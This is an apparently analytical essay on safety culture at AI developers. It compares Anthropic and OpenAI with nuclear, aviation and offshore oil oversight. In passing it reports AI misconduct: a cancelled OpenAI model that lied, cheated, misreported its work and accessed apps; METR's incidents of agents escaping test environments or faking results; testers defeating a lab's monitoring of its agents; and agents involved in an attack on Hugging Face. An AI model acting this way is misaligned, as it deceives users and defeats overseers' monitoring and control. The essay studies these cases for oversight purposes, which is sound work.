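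The strongest evidence that OpenAI was sincere is that its own researchers found the faults before any customer could. No law required the company to cancel, and outsiders don't seem to have known about the test results. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had launched the flattering GPT-4o update even though some expert testers had doubts.

OpenAI also gave up fairly little by cancelling the model. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two related models, Sol and Luna, the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It published the safety report for the successor, GPT-6.2, on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. A model that misreports its own work is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI's safety and commercial interests partly overlapped. The timing was also convenient, because AI executives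 were due at the White House the next day and Altman was due to open OpenAI's developer conference.

An assessor could learn more from the records of the two tests than from the announcement. If GPT-6.2 passed the same tests at the same threshold, OpenAI held to its standard, but if OpenAI changed the tests or lowered the threshold in October, the cancellation would look more like a postponement for appearances.

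### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have publicly cancelled a model or paused training in this way. It may have delayed launches without announcing them, so an assessor should ask for a list of any delays.

The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that Google executives had repeatedly refused to release a chatbot that two of its engineers had built years earlier, at least once because it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public the following March. Bloomberg reported that a senior manager had overruled a risk evaluation by members of her team that found Bard wasn't ready. She replied that the decision hadn't been hers alone. Google's caution had lasted while no rival was offering a popular chatbot, when waiting carried the least competitive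 risk.

### Calls for everyone to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed him. All three companies went on releasing models. A company can do both without hypocrisy, because it may want the whole industry to slow down but be unwilling to slow down alone. But Altman also warned that companies didn't yet have adequate safeguards to control the most capable systems, which would give OpenAI a reason to stop whatever its competitors did. OpenAI's training pause that month was consistent with his warning, but it lasted only about a week.

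ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) sets out the strategic explanation for the warnings. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, elections were approaching, and the warnings helped them set the terms of their own regulation. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, argued that talk of human extinction draws attention away from existing harms, such as the use of AI to kill people in war. The leaders risked annoying President Trump, who had dismissed such dangers as a hoax, but they risked little else because rules he opposed were unlikely to bind them soon.

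Talks between the companies could produce better evidence. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in mid-September that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and didn't need an exemption from competition law to do it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). If he is right, the companies can't easily blame competition law if they fail to agree on safety measures. A signed agreement with dates, outside checks and penalties would constrain the companies enough to be much stronger evidence than the September statements.

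The leaders' main argument against stopping alone is that it would hand the lead to less careful rivals. Anthropic wrote in February that if one developer paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). This could well be true of a long halt, because a company that stopped for two years would lose its customers, many of its researchers and most of its influence over how others behave.

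But if a leader believes that a rival would run a 10% risk of catastrophe, the same argument seems to justify running a 9% risk. Each company can also believe that it is the most careful, and if three companies believe this, at least two are wrong. The argument also depends on rivals not responding to a good example, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks much like Anthropic's within months of its first policy. OpenAI's experience in August also suggests that a leading developer can withstand a delay of several weeks, so the argument is a weak reason for refusing a short one.

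Leaders who rely on this argument could make it easier to check by stating in advance when they would stop even if nobody else did. Anthropic's new policy does this to a small extent. Time reported that the company still promises to delay development if its leaders think both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. But the leaders judge both conditions themselves, so they can avoid the delay by concluding that a rival is slightly ahead. The promise would be much stronger if it named a level of risk and let someone outside the company decide whether a model had reached it.

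## Rapid growth, commercial pressure and employee shares

Employees learn what a company's leaders care about by watching them make decisions, and many people at AI developers have not worked there long enough to see many decisions. Anthropic's staff more than doubled in the ten months to September 2026. In November the company sold shares to the public, which made many of its employees rich. Fast growth, commercial pressure and share ownership could each weaken a safety culture. All three were present at Anthropic at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

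### How new the staff are

The 2023 figures below come from The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*. The later OpenAI figures come from Fortune (2026), which cited the Financial Times. Anthropic's December 2025 figure comes from Fortune (2025), and the other two Anthropic figures come from its registration filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

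| Company | Date | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 |
| OpenAI | Late 2023 | 770 |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | About 4,500 |
| OpenAI | End of 2026 | About 8,000 (target) |
| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 |
| Anthropic | Late 2023 | 300 |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | About 940 |
| Anthropic | 4 December 2025 | About 2,300 |
| Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | About 5,300 |

At least 3,000 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, or 57%, had therefore joined in the previous ten months, and more if anyone had left. If OpenAI meets its target, at least 44% of its staff at the end of 2026 will have joined since March. On the aircraft carriers the Berkeley researchers studied, almost everyone left within 40 months of arriving. If arrivals were spread evenly, roughly a quarter of the crew had been aboard for less than ten months.

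Newcomers learn the unwritten rules mostly from the people around them. If a new employee has five colleagues drawn at random from the company, the chance that at most one is a veteran of more than ten months is less than 2% when newcomers make up a quarter of the staff, and about 29% when they make up 57%. A company can avoid leaving newcomers with so few experienced colleagues by spreading its veterans across teams.

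The economist Roberto Weber tested how growth affects coordination in a 2006 experiment. Each member of a group chose how much effort to make, and the group's earnings depended on whoever made the least, much as one careless person can defeat a safety procedure. Groups that started with twelve people usually collapsed to the lowest effort. When Weber started with pairs and added people slowly, several groups kept effort high as they grew to twelve, provided the newcomers had seen how the earlier rounds went. The stakes were small, but the experiment suggests that an AI company should hire gradually and have new staff study its past incidents and the launches it delayed.

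In November 2024, Amodei said Anthropic had deliberately cut back hiring to maintain quality, according to Contrary Research. Its staff grew more than fivefold over the next two years.

Newcomers can also improve a safety culture. The organizational theorist James March showed in a 1991 simulation that a steady supply of recruits helps an organization keep learning, because they haven't yet absorbed what everyone else believes. An engineer in her first week may be the only person who finds it odd that a monitor is off every night.

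Which teams the new employees join also matters. Fortune reported that in 2025 Anthropic was hiring "an army of salespeople", customer support engineers and marketing staff. The team that tests for dangerous abilities could therefore still consist mostly of veterans, but its members would be a shrinking minority in a company where more and more people have sales targets.

### From research group to listed company

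*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, and most of the early staff came from the AI safety community. At that stage, a delayed model disappointed few people outside the company. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier.

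Most of that business could go elsewhere. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that companies were starting to resist the cost of AI, and that Anthropic was especially exposed because it relies on business customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, or about 12 years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Anthropic will need much higher sales to pay for them, which depend on releasing new models on time.

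The listing on 19 November 2026 added public shareholders. Legal experts quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) thought that worry about the share price could cloud judgment on questions such as whether to delay a risky model.

Research on other listed companies gives this some support. In a survey of about 400 financial executives that John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal published in 2005, 80% said they would cut spending on things like research and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found in 2017 that workplaces had more injuries in years when their company only just met analysts' forecasts than in years when it missed them or beat them comfortably. Injuries are a poor guide to the risk of a disaster, but the pattern suggests that managers meet forecasts partly by working people harder or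 neglecting safety.

Three former employees and two people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision of AI that puts safety and people at the centre. The spokesperson was describing espoused values, while the five sources were describing what happens inside the company. Five unnamed people can't show how widespread a problem is in a company of more than 5,000, and "at times" could mean anything from a few careless meetings to a skipped test.

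The complaint is plausible, since other young companies have had similar experiences. In a 2001 study of high-technology start-ups in Silicon Valley, James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton found that more staff left, especially the longest-serving, when leaders moved away from the founders' way of managing people. A growing AI company could therefore lose experienced staff while it needs them to teach newcomers.

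OpenAI's staff face commercial pressure too. *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (PYMNTS, December 2026) reported that the company wanted employees to concentrate on short-term revenue rather than gaining users. Such an instruction can affect safety without mentioning it, because staff notice what their leaders measure.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public has to describe the risks, and buyers can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had good reason to list every danger they could, so the list is weak evidence of what worries its staff. Still, the list has some remarkable entries, including a warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic also said that its models do a growing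 share of its research, including safety research, and that their misbehaviour could undermine that work.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation and must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty gives directors legal room to accept a costly delay but doesn't oblige them to. Unlike the nuclear definitions of safety culture, it doesn't rank safety above other goals. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so members of the public who are at risk cannot. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought the company had kept wide leeway to judge for itself whether it was benefiting society.

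Anthropic's structure protects it from impatient outside investors. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake elects most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. But the seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could join forces against the trustees in a dispute over holding back a model for a couple of months.

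Mowshowitz read the filing as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and concluded that the company wouldn't slow down on its own. Amodei sounded much firmer on the day of the listing, when he promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe, and not to give in to business pressure. Assessors can hold the company to that promise when a delay would hurt its share price and its rivals aren't waiting.

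### How employees get and sell their shares

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares. Anthropic attributed a $1.9 billion rise in share-based pay in the first half of 2026 to hiring, compared with $510 million in cash, according to EconoTimes. Shares usually vest over about four years, so employees earn them in instalments and lose the rest if they leave. Many companies give new staff no shares until they have stayed for a year. OpenAI ended this waiting period in December 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported, partly so that newcomers would take risks without fearing dismissal before they had earned any shares. The change should also make it a little easier for them to raise concerns.

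While a company is private, its employees can't sell on a stock exchange. They usually have to wait for a tender offer, in which investors buy shares at a set price during a limited period. OpenAI's current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025 at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. The company decides when to hold such a sale and who may take part, so it has some power even over shares that have already vested. (OpenAI's old exit agreements, which tied vested equity to silence, went much further.)

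After a listing, a lock-up stops insiders from selling everything at once. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists further releases on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, though these include other investors' shares.

NPR estimates the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. If that total includes the seven co-founders, who have more than $20 billion each, the average for everyone else is at most about $17 million. Recent hires probably have far less.

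### What a delay costs an employee

Suppose the researcher whose model helped with a biological weapon in six of fifty tests owns $5 million of shares, and delaying the launch would cut her company's valuation by 10%. If her report leads to a delay, she loses $500,000. If her colleagues together own $232 billion of shares, they lose about $23 billion, and she may worry more about their reaction than about her own money.

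Her loss may be temporary, though. If the price recovers after the launch and she could have sold only a tenth of her shares before then, the delay costs her $50,000. If the delay comes just before a tender offer in which she had planned to sell $2 million of shares to buy a house, it costs her $200,000. She therefore has the most reason to keep quiet in the weeks before a large sale.

A disaster would hurt her as a shareholder too. If it made her shares worthless, a launch with a 2% chance of disaster would cost her $100,000 on average, still much less than the $500,000 she would lose from the delay. Financially, she should prefer the delay only if the chance of disaster is above 10%, which is far too high a risk to impose on the people a biological weapon might kill.

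Few people would knowingly make that trade. The more likely danger is that she sincerely comes to believe that the new wording of her questions explains the six answers. In a 2010 study by Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman, people who took one side in the sale of a company gave valuations that favoured their side, even when they were paid to be accurate.

### Research on shares, risk and silence

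The most relevant study is about accounting. Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal found in 2016 that companies gave ordinary employees more stock options while they were misreporting their finances. Among those companies, the ones that gave more options were less likely to face allegations from whistleblowers. This is consistent with options discouraging people from speaking up, but the more generous companies may also have had happier staff. The effect may be weaker at AI developers, because exposing a fraud can ruin a company and delaying a model by a month usually won't.

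Options can encourage more risk-taking than shares do. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. If that price is $80 and the share trades at $100, the option holder gains $40 if the share rises to $140 but loses only $20 if it falls to $60. Someone who owned the share itself would gain or lose $40. Adam Wowak and colleagues found in 2015 that companies had more product recalls when their chief executives received more of their pay in options, though the link was weaker for founders. Francesco Bova and colleagues found the same year that companies took less risk when ordinary employees owned more of their shares.

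Share ownership therefore affects caution in different ways. None of these studies covered AI companies or measured whether staff report dangerous test results, so they are more useful for suggesting questions than for making predictions.

### Why wealth might help

The researcher could sell a tenth of her $5 million in shares on the first day of trading for $500,000 before tax, enough to live on for several years if she lost her job. Critics at a private company can't do this, and respondents to the Movchan Agency poll commonly gave fear of losing shares as a reason for staying silent. A listing reduces that fear, because an employer can't easily stop employees selling vested shares on a stock exchange once the lock-up ends.

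Some of the employees a listing frees financially will leave. Palazzolo raised the question in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, published on the day of the listing. A 2015 study by the economist Shai Bernstein suggests that a listing could have this effect. He compared technology companies that listed with others that filed to list and then withdrew, using swings in the stock market to separate the effect of listing from differences between the companies. The companies that listed lost more of their skilled inventors. At Anthropic, the early employees who came because of AI safety probably have the most money and so are freest to leave. The newcomers who remain have mostly unvested shares, which they would lose if the company fired them.

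Staff who accept less than they could earn elsewhere may care more about the mission than about the share price. Amodei said in 2025 that many Anthropic employees had turned down very large offers from Meta. That is some evidence of commitment, but employees who expected Anthropic's value to rise sharply also had a financial reason to stay. Investors valued the company at $183 billion in late 2025 and at more than $1 trillion after it listed a year later.

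### Data that could settle the question

Share sales have known dates, so a company can check whether its staff report fewer concerns just before them. At the median rate that NAVEX found, 5,300 employees would make about 85 reports a year, or six or seven every four weeks. Receiving only three in the four weeks before one sale would be weak evidence of a real drop, since three or fewer would arrive by chance about 11% of the time. The same drop before each of five sales would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

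Anthropic's release dates are hard to use for this because several are only two weeks apart and they fall around the winter holidays, when people probably report less anyway. Contractors who own no shares would make a useful comparison. If their reports held steady while employees' reports fell, the shares would be the most likely explanation. The company should also count the concerns that arrive just after each sale, which would show whether people had been waiting to sell before reporting them.

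To test the effect of growth, an assessor could compare skipped tests and late repairs in teams with many newcomers and teams with few. For commercial pressure, the best evidence would be a list of every launch date that testers asked to move, with the reasons for each decision and how close the decision was to a financial results announcement or a promise to a customer. Without waiting for the data, a company could use cash instead of shares to pay the people who approve launches. Anthropic already wants its trustees to have no financial stake in the company, and the same reasoning applies to the people who interpret test results.

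## How regulators and industry bodies inspect safety culture

Unlike an AI developer, the owner of a US nuclear plant can't decide whether outsiders see its records of skipped tests and late repairs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at every operating plant, usually at least two, and the owner must give them an office and immediate access to the site. Hatz found that researchers who write about AI regulation often treat the NRC as a possible model. NRC inspectors have systematically looked for signs of poor safety culture for about twenty years. They started after a near-disaster whose warning signs the on-site inspectors had seen but not understood.

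### A hole in a well-rated reactor

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a pineapple-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes, probably for several years, and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held in the cooling water, and it had begun to bulge and crack, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors. If the lining and the backup systems had both failed, the core would probably have melted. The workers found the hole by chance while repairing the tubes, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*.

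The NRC's resident inspectors at Davis-Besse knew about boric acid on the reactor vessel's lid and about air monitors clogged with it. They didn't realize that these could be signs of serious damage, so they didn't fully report them to colleagues who might have recognized the problem. The agency considered the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a "good performer" during the years when the steel was corroding, so it inspected the plant less. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, an NRC brochure, adds that the industry and the agency had agreed in 1993 that someone would notice such a leak before it did much harm.

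The NRC had another chance in 2001, when cracks at a different plant led it to ask owners of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year or explain why they could wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a shutdown planned for March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the reactor, but the agency compromised on mid-February. The NRC's own estimate of the risk was above the level it normally accepted, and GAO found even that estimate too low. In 2006 FirstEnergy accepted $28 million in penalties and acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the reactor.

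An NRC task force concluded that the damage to the Davis-Besse reactor was preventable, and EHS Today summarized the underlying cause as the lack of a safety culture. The reactor stayed shut for two years. FirstEnergy's restart plan promised an independent evaluation of the plant's culture, which Performance, Safety, and Health Associates delivered as *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003). The NRC then reviewed 20 outside assessments of the plant before declaring itself satisfied in 2009.

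### How inspectors record culture

In 2004 Congress's auditors urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to find better ways of noticing early that a plant was becoming less safe. The agency disagreed, but that August its commissioners approved a limited change: inspectors would have to learn more about safety culture from what they already saw. The commissioners rejected both a regulation on safety culture and a routine inspection of it, and they told staff not to survey plant employees.

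Since 2006, NRC inspectors who find a fault that is more than minor have also looked for its main cause in the plant's culture. The NRC groups the possible causes into three areas: human performance, finding and fixing problems, and whether staff feel free to raise concerns. Suppose a pump fails because a mechanic fitted the wrong part. If he skipped a step in his instructions, the inspector would probably choose a cause under human performance. If the plant had known since last year that the instructions were wrong, the cause would be its failure to fix them.

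The NRC also grades each finding by how dangerous the fault was, from green (very low) through white and yellow to red. The grades largely determine how closely it supervises the plant, including the plant's culture:

| Level | What usually puts a plant there | What the NRC does about culture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only green findings | Labels findings by cause and raises any pattern with managers |
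| 2 | One or two white findings | Checks that the company considered culture as a cause |
| 3 | Three white findings in one area, or one yellow | May evaluate the culture itself if the company overlooked a weakness |
| 4 | One red finding, several yellow ones, or long-unsolved problems | Expects an outside assessment and also carries out its own |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | Doesn't let the plant operate |

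At level 4, NRC inspectors must also ask whether their own agency noticed the decline and responded properly.

### Whether the labels give enough warning

An NRC team reviewed 15 years of this work and rated the oversight of culture "highly effective" at level 4 but only "partially effective" at the first two levels (McKenna, 2023, *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review*). The system was best at explaining a plant's decline after it happened, although the commissioners had wanted early warning.

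The labels do have some predictive value. Among level 1 plants with at least 14 human performance labels in a year, 42% needed closer supervision the following year, compared with 18% of the others. But only about one plant in ten had that many labels. Out of 100 plants, roughly 4 of the 10 with many labels and 16 of the other 90 would need closer supervision the next year, so the count would miss about four fifths of the plants that were about to get worse. Inspectors also label about 80% of all green findings, so a plant with many labels nearly always has many findings, and a simple count of findings might have predicted closer supervision almost as well.

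In 2015 the NRC made its warning system much less sensitive by raising the number of similar findings needed to trigger a formal warning about human performance or problem-solving. It based the new threshold on figures from 2009 to 2013. In the five years after the change, the number of green findings fell by almost 75%, mainly because the agency had changed how it screened them, so a plant with the same problems as before would have received about a quarter as many findings. No plant had received either warning between the change and the review.

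That same year the NRC raised the threshold for level 3 from two white findings in one area to three. The Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi had three white findings in four years and then a yellow one. The review team thought that examining culture earlier might have prevented some of the later problems at such plants. NRC managers replied that the agency had deliberately raised the threshold for all its stronger responses and that this was consistent with the commissioners' 2004 request.

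The evidence that full assessments at level 4 work is encouraging but limited. Only five plants have had one since 2006, and McKenna reports that none has fallen back to level 3 or 4. But two of the five, Fort Calhoun and Pilgrim, closed permanently within a few years, and plants in very bad condition tend to improve anyway. Two plants that reached level 3 in 2008 with known cultural problems offer a better comparison. Inspectors accepted the owners' analyses and chose not to evaluate the culture themselves. By 2011 both plants were under the most intensive supervision.

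### Grades that only chief executives hear

The nuclear industry also inspects itself. In December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, it founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and described how it worked around 2010. About 20 people visited each site every two years. A third were permanent INPO staff and the rest were on loan from the industry, though never from the company under inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two more on site, where they watched people work and tested operators in a simulator. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to tick boxes.

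INPO gave each site a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president read the grades aloud to the chief executives of all 26 nuclear companies in a private meeting. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others, and a plant with a 5 had to shut down. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when setting premiums.

Confidentiality made it easier for nuclear plant staff to be frank with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). An engineer who shows an INPO reviewer a badly maintained valve can expect advice, and INPO removes the plant's name before it shares the lesson with others. If the conversation could end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit, the company's lawyers would want to be in the room. Executives also had a reason to listen to INPO, because a serious accident at any plant could have ruined them all. The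 political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason.

The Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania showed the limits of private pressure. In December 1984, INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" and described the problems as longstanding, according to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The following year, an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls. INPO repeatedly pressed the company's managers, with little success. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry" in a report, and the company's president resigned in February 1988 (Three Mile Island Alert, 2019).

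INPO's evaluators had recognized the decline more than two years before the shutdown, but they got results only after the NRC's order. People near the plant didn't know about the 1984 evaluation, so they couldn't complain about it to the company or the government. A public interest group sued for safety reports that INPO had given the NRC, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily. The NRC's own assessments are much more open. In June 2026 it invited the public to question inspectors at an online meeting about 17 reactors, including Peach Bottom's.

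Self-inspection has worked less well without the backing of a strong regulator. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling cites a voluntary programme that let large US investment banks assess their own risks from 2004. The regulator's chairman ended it in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed". In the chemical industry, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members of a voluntary safety and environmental programme were improving more slowly than non-members.

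### What Boeing's employees told an outside panel

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has required airlines to have a safety management system since 2015 and extended the rule to aircraft manufacturers in 2024. Boeing had told the agency in 2009 that it expected the benefits to be small and preferred a voluntary approach. In a 2015 settlement, Boeing promised to introduce a system, and in 2020, after the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA accepted the system at Boeing's airliner business.

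Congress had ordered an independent study of Boeing in 2020, as Koenig (2024) reported. The panel started work in March 2023 and published its findings in February 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. Its members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents and analysed seven surveys by the company and two unions. They also held over 250 interviews of at least an hour each, with people from assembly workers to a board member, as well as FAA staff. They concluded that there was a "disconnect" between senior managers and everyone else:

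| Boeing's account | What the panel found |
|---|---|
| Its safety management system meets international standards | Many employees didn't know its purpose, and the procedures kept changing |
| Staff can report concerns confidentially through a portal called Speak Up | Staff doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers, who didn't always record the reports |
| It doesn't tolerate retaliation | A manager who set someone's pay could also investigate that person's report |
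| Engineers who approve designs on the FAA's behalf now have separate supervisors | Some rarely dealt with the new supervisors and still answered to the old ones |

An inspector who read only the documents would have missed most of the right-hand column. The panel also found that product safety accounted for about 4% of executives' annual bonus in 2022.

The study had weaknesses. Boeing arranged the interviews, and its lawyers briefed some employees beforehand. Confidentiality agreements kept the company's internal information out of the report, and the panel didn't study another manufacturer for comparison. Even so, the interviews and the union surveys produced similar findings, and the briefed employees were more likely to hold back criticism than to invent it. The panel reported what "many" or "some" employees thought instead of giving numbers, so a later team couldn't easily measure whether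 Boeing had improved.

The panel also heard of cases in which FAA managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled the FAA's own specialists without consulting them. The regulator was also responsible for part of the failure at Davis-Besse.

### Norway puts culture into its rules

Since 2002, Norway's regulations have required offshore oil and gas companies to promote a sound health, safety and environment culture, a kind of requirement the NRC's commissioners had refused to impose. The regulator, now called the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, audits companies and surveys offshore workers every two years. It also publishes an annual count of dangerous events such as gas leaks, and can compare this count with the workers' answers.

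The rule didn't prevent the blowout under the Snorre A platform in 2004. The regulator's cooperative style also had a downside. In 2019 Norway's auditor general examined several cases and found that companies had left known faults uncorrected, and that the regulator had been slow to check on them or use its stronger powers.

### Objections to regulating culture

Two competent inspectors can disagree about why a pump failed. The stable share of findings labelled with a cause shows only that inspectors use labels about equally often each year, though the NRC's review team took it as evidence that they understand the system. A better test would be to give several inspectors the same twenty findings and see how often they chose the same cause. In 2014 an NRC working group found that the labels were one of the two parts of the system that regulators and companies commented on most. The agency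 responded by replacing inspectors' judgment of whether a plant could solve its problems with counts, which then stopped producing warnings. That judgment was probably worth keeping, even though it was subjective.

Companies can also learn to appear safe during inspections. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where serious safety problems persisted even though companies formally complied with the rules. An inspector who works at a plant for years is harder to fool than a visiting one, but is also more likely to grow fond of the staff, so the NRC moves its resident inspectors after seven years at most.

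An inspector still has to follow up what people report. In 2007 the NRC received a letter about guards who slept on duty at Peach Bottom. It had the authority to enter the plant, but it passed the complaint to the plant's owner, which found no evidence. Then a guard's videos of sleeping colleagues appeared on television, and the owner fired the security contractor, according to a letter from the watchdog group POGO (2007) to the NRC's chairman. The next year, the NRC sent a team to find out whether staff felt able to raise concerns, and reported the results in *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station Safety Conscious Work Environment Inspection Report* (2008).

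A more basic objection is that nobody can order people to care about safety. The NRC largely accepts this. Its nine traits are expectations, and it ties only one part of safety culture directly to a legal requirement, the ban on punishing employees who raise safety concerns. It can't fine a plant because the staff are complacent, but it can act if they miss a required repair. This approach lets companies decide how to improve and gives them something specific to contest if they think an inspector is wrong. It can also catch problems early. McKenna describes a plant where the NRC asked the owner to look into a possible problem in the radiation protection department. The owner found that people were afraid to speak up and fixed this before the department's work suffered.

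Under the NRC's method, inspectors start with a physical fault and then ask why it happened, so they don't have to choose between examining equipment and examining culture. Some engineers worry that attention to culture will distract inspectors from equipment, and Davis-Besse supports their concern. Inspectors there needed to know what boric acid does to steel, and an expert interviewer without that knowledge might also have missed the danger. Regular culture assessments don't have to take much time, since the 2023 review team suggested sending four or five people to each plant for a week every two or three years.

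### What made inspection work

Nuclear inspectors could rely on the threat of closure because a plant needs a licence to operate. The shutdowns at Davis-Besse and Peach Bottom each lasted about two years or longer. The threat also made operators take INPO's private criticism more seriously. But closing a reactor is so expensive that the NRC hesitated in 2001, even though it had good reason to close one. Smaller penalties that an agency is willing to use may be more effective than a large one it avoids. AI developers in the United States don't need a licence to train a model, so a regulator there would first have to gain the power to withhold something developers depend on.

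The right to enter lets inspectors see work that nobody prepared for them, such as a repair at night or an argument about a deadline. They also need training to understand what they see. Most NRC inspectors learn about safety culture from a self-study exercise and a computer course. Those who had trained as specialist assessors told the review team that they could recognize developing problems and discuss them with a plant before the problems became serious.

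A shared interest in avoiding accidents is the hardest condition to reproduce. In the 1980s most US nuclear companies were regional monopolies and had little to gain from one another's accidents. AI developers may win customers when a rival has a minor accident, but they would have more reason to help one another avoid a disaster large enough to make governments restrict the whole industry.

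## How outsiders assess AI developers, and proposals for better access

Outsiders judge AI developers mostly from what the companies publish and what employees tell reporters, because nobody can walk into one the way NRC inspectors can a nuclear plant.

### Why culture is hard to see from outside

Some secrecy is legitimate, because a company that described its security in detail would help thieves. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, found that leading developers were disclosing less than before and that independent tests didn't always confirm what they reported. If a company publishes nothing about how it handles staff concerns, an outsider can't tell whether it has no procedure or just hasn't described one.

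AI developers use models internally before release, and some models are never released. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "portfolio blindness" for the mistake of checking a company's best-known product and overlooking a riskier internal model.

Outsiders have few accidents to study either. The investigations of BP and NASA revealed so much because investigators got access to both organizations' files after disasters. METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The categories, such as escaping a test environment or faking results, describe the agents' conduct, not the staff's.

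Most people who could judge whether a company rushed a test either work for an AI developer, used to work for one, or own shares in one. The companies also choose which of these people get access, and can choose someone else for the next assessment.

The access companies allow can still be valuable. METR lists two three-week exercises in 2026 in which outsiders tried to defeat a company's monitoring of its own agents, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. The testers found new weaknesses in both. At OpenAI, they also learned that the company wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testers arrived, which they couldn't have learned from any public document. But METR's list consists mainly of reviews of models, risk reports and monitoring systems, and includes no study of how staff decide whether to stop work.

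### Six days at OpenAI

Jackson and Ford report that the three outside researchers who examined the attack on Hugging Face had six days to review more than a thousand long transcripts and over a million message board entries. If all three had worked ten hours a day and skipped the transcripts, they would have had about two thirds of a second for each entry. They had to rely on one of OpenAI's models for much of the reading, and that model had taken part in the incident.

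OpenAI also restricted the researchers to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which was 18 of the roughly 55 days between the first sighting of the message board and the first attempts to stop the agents. The period included the alert in June and the outage in July, but not the sighting in May or the week in which OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. An investigation of what staff knew would have needed to cover those missing weeks, although OpenAI hadn't asked the researchers to investigate its staff.

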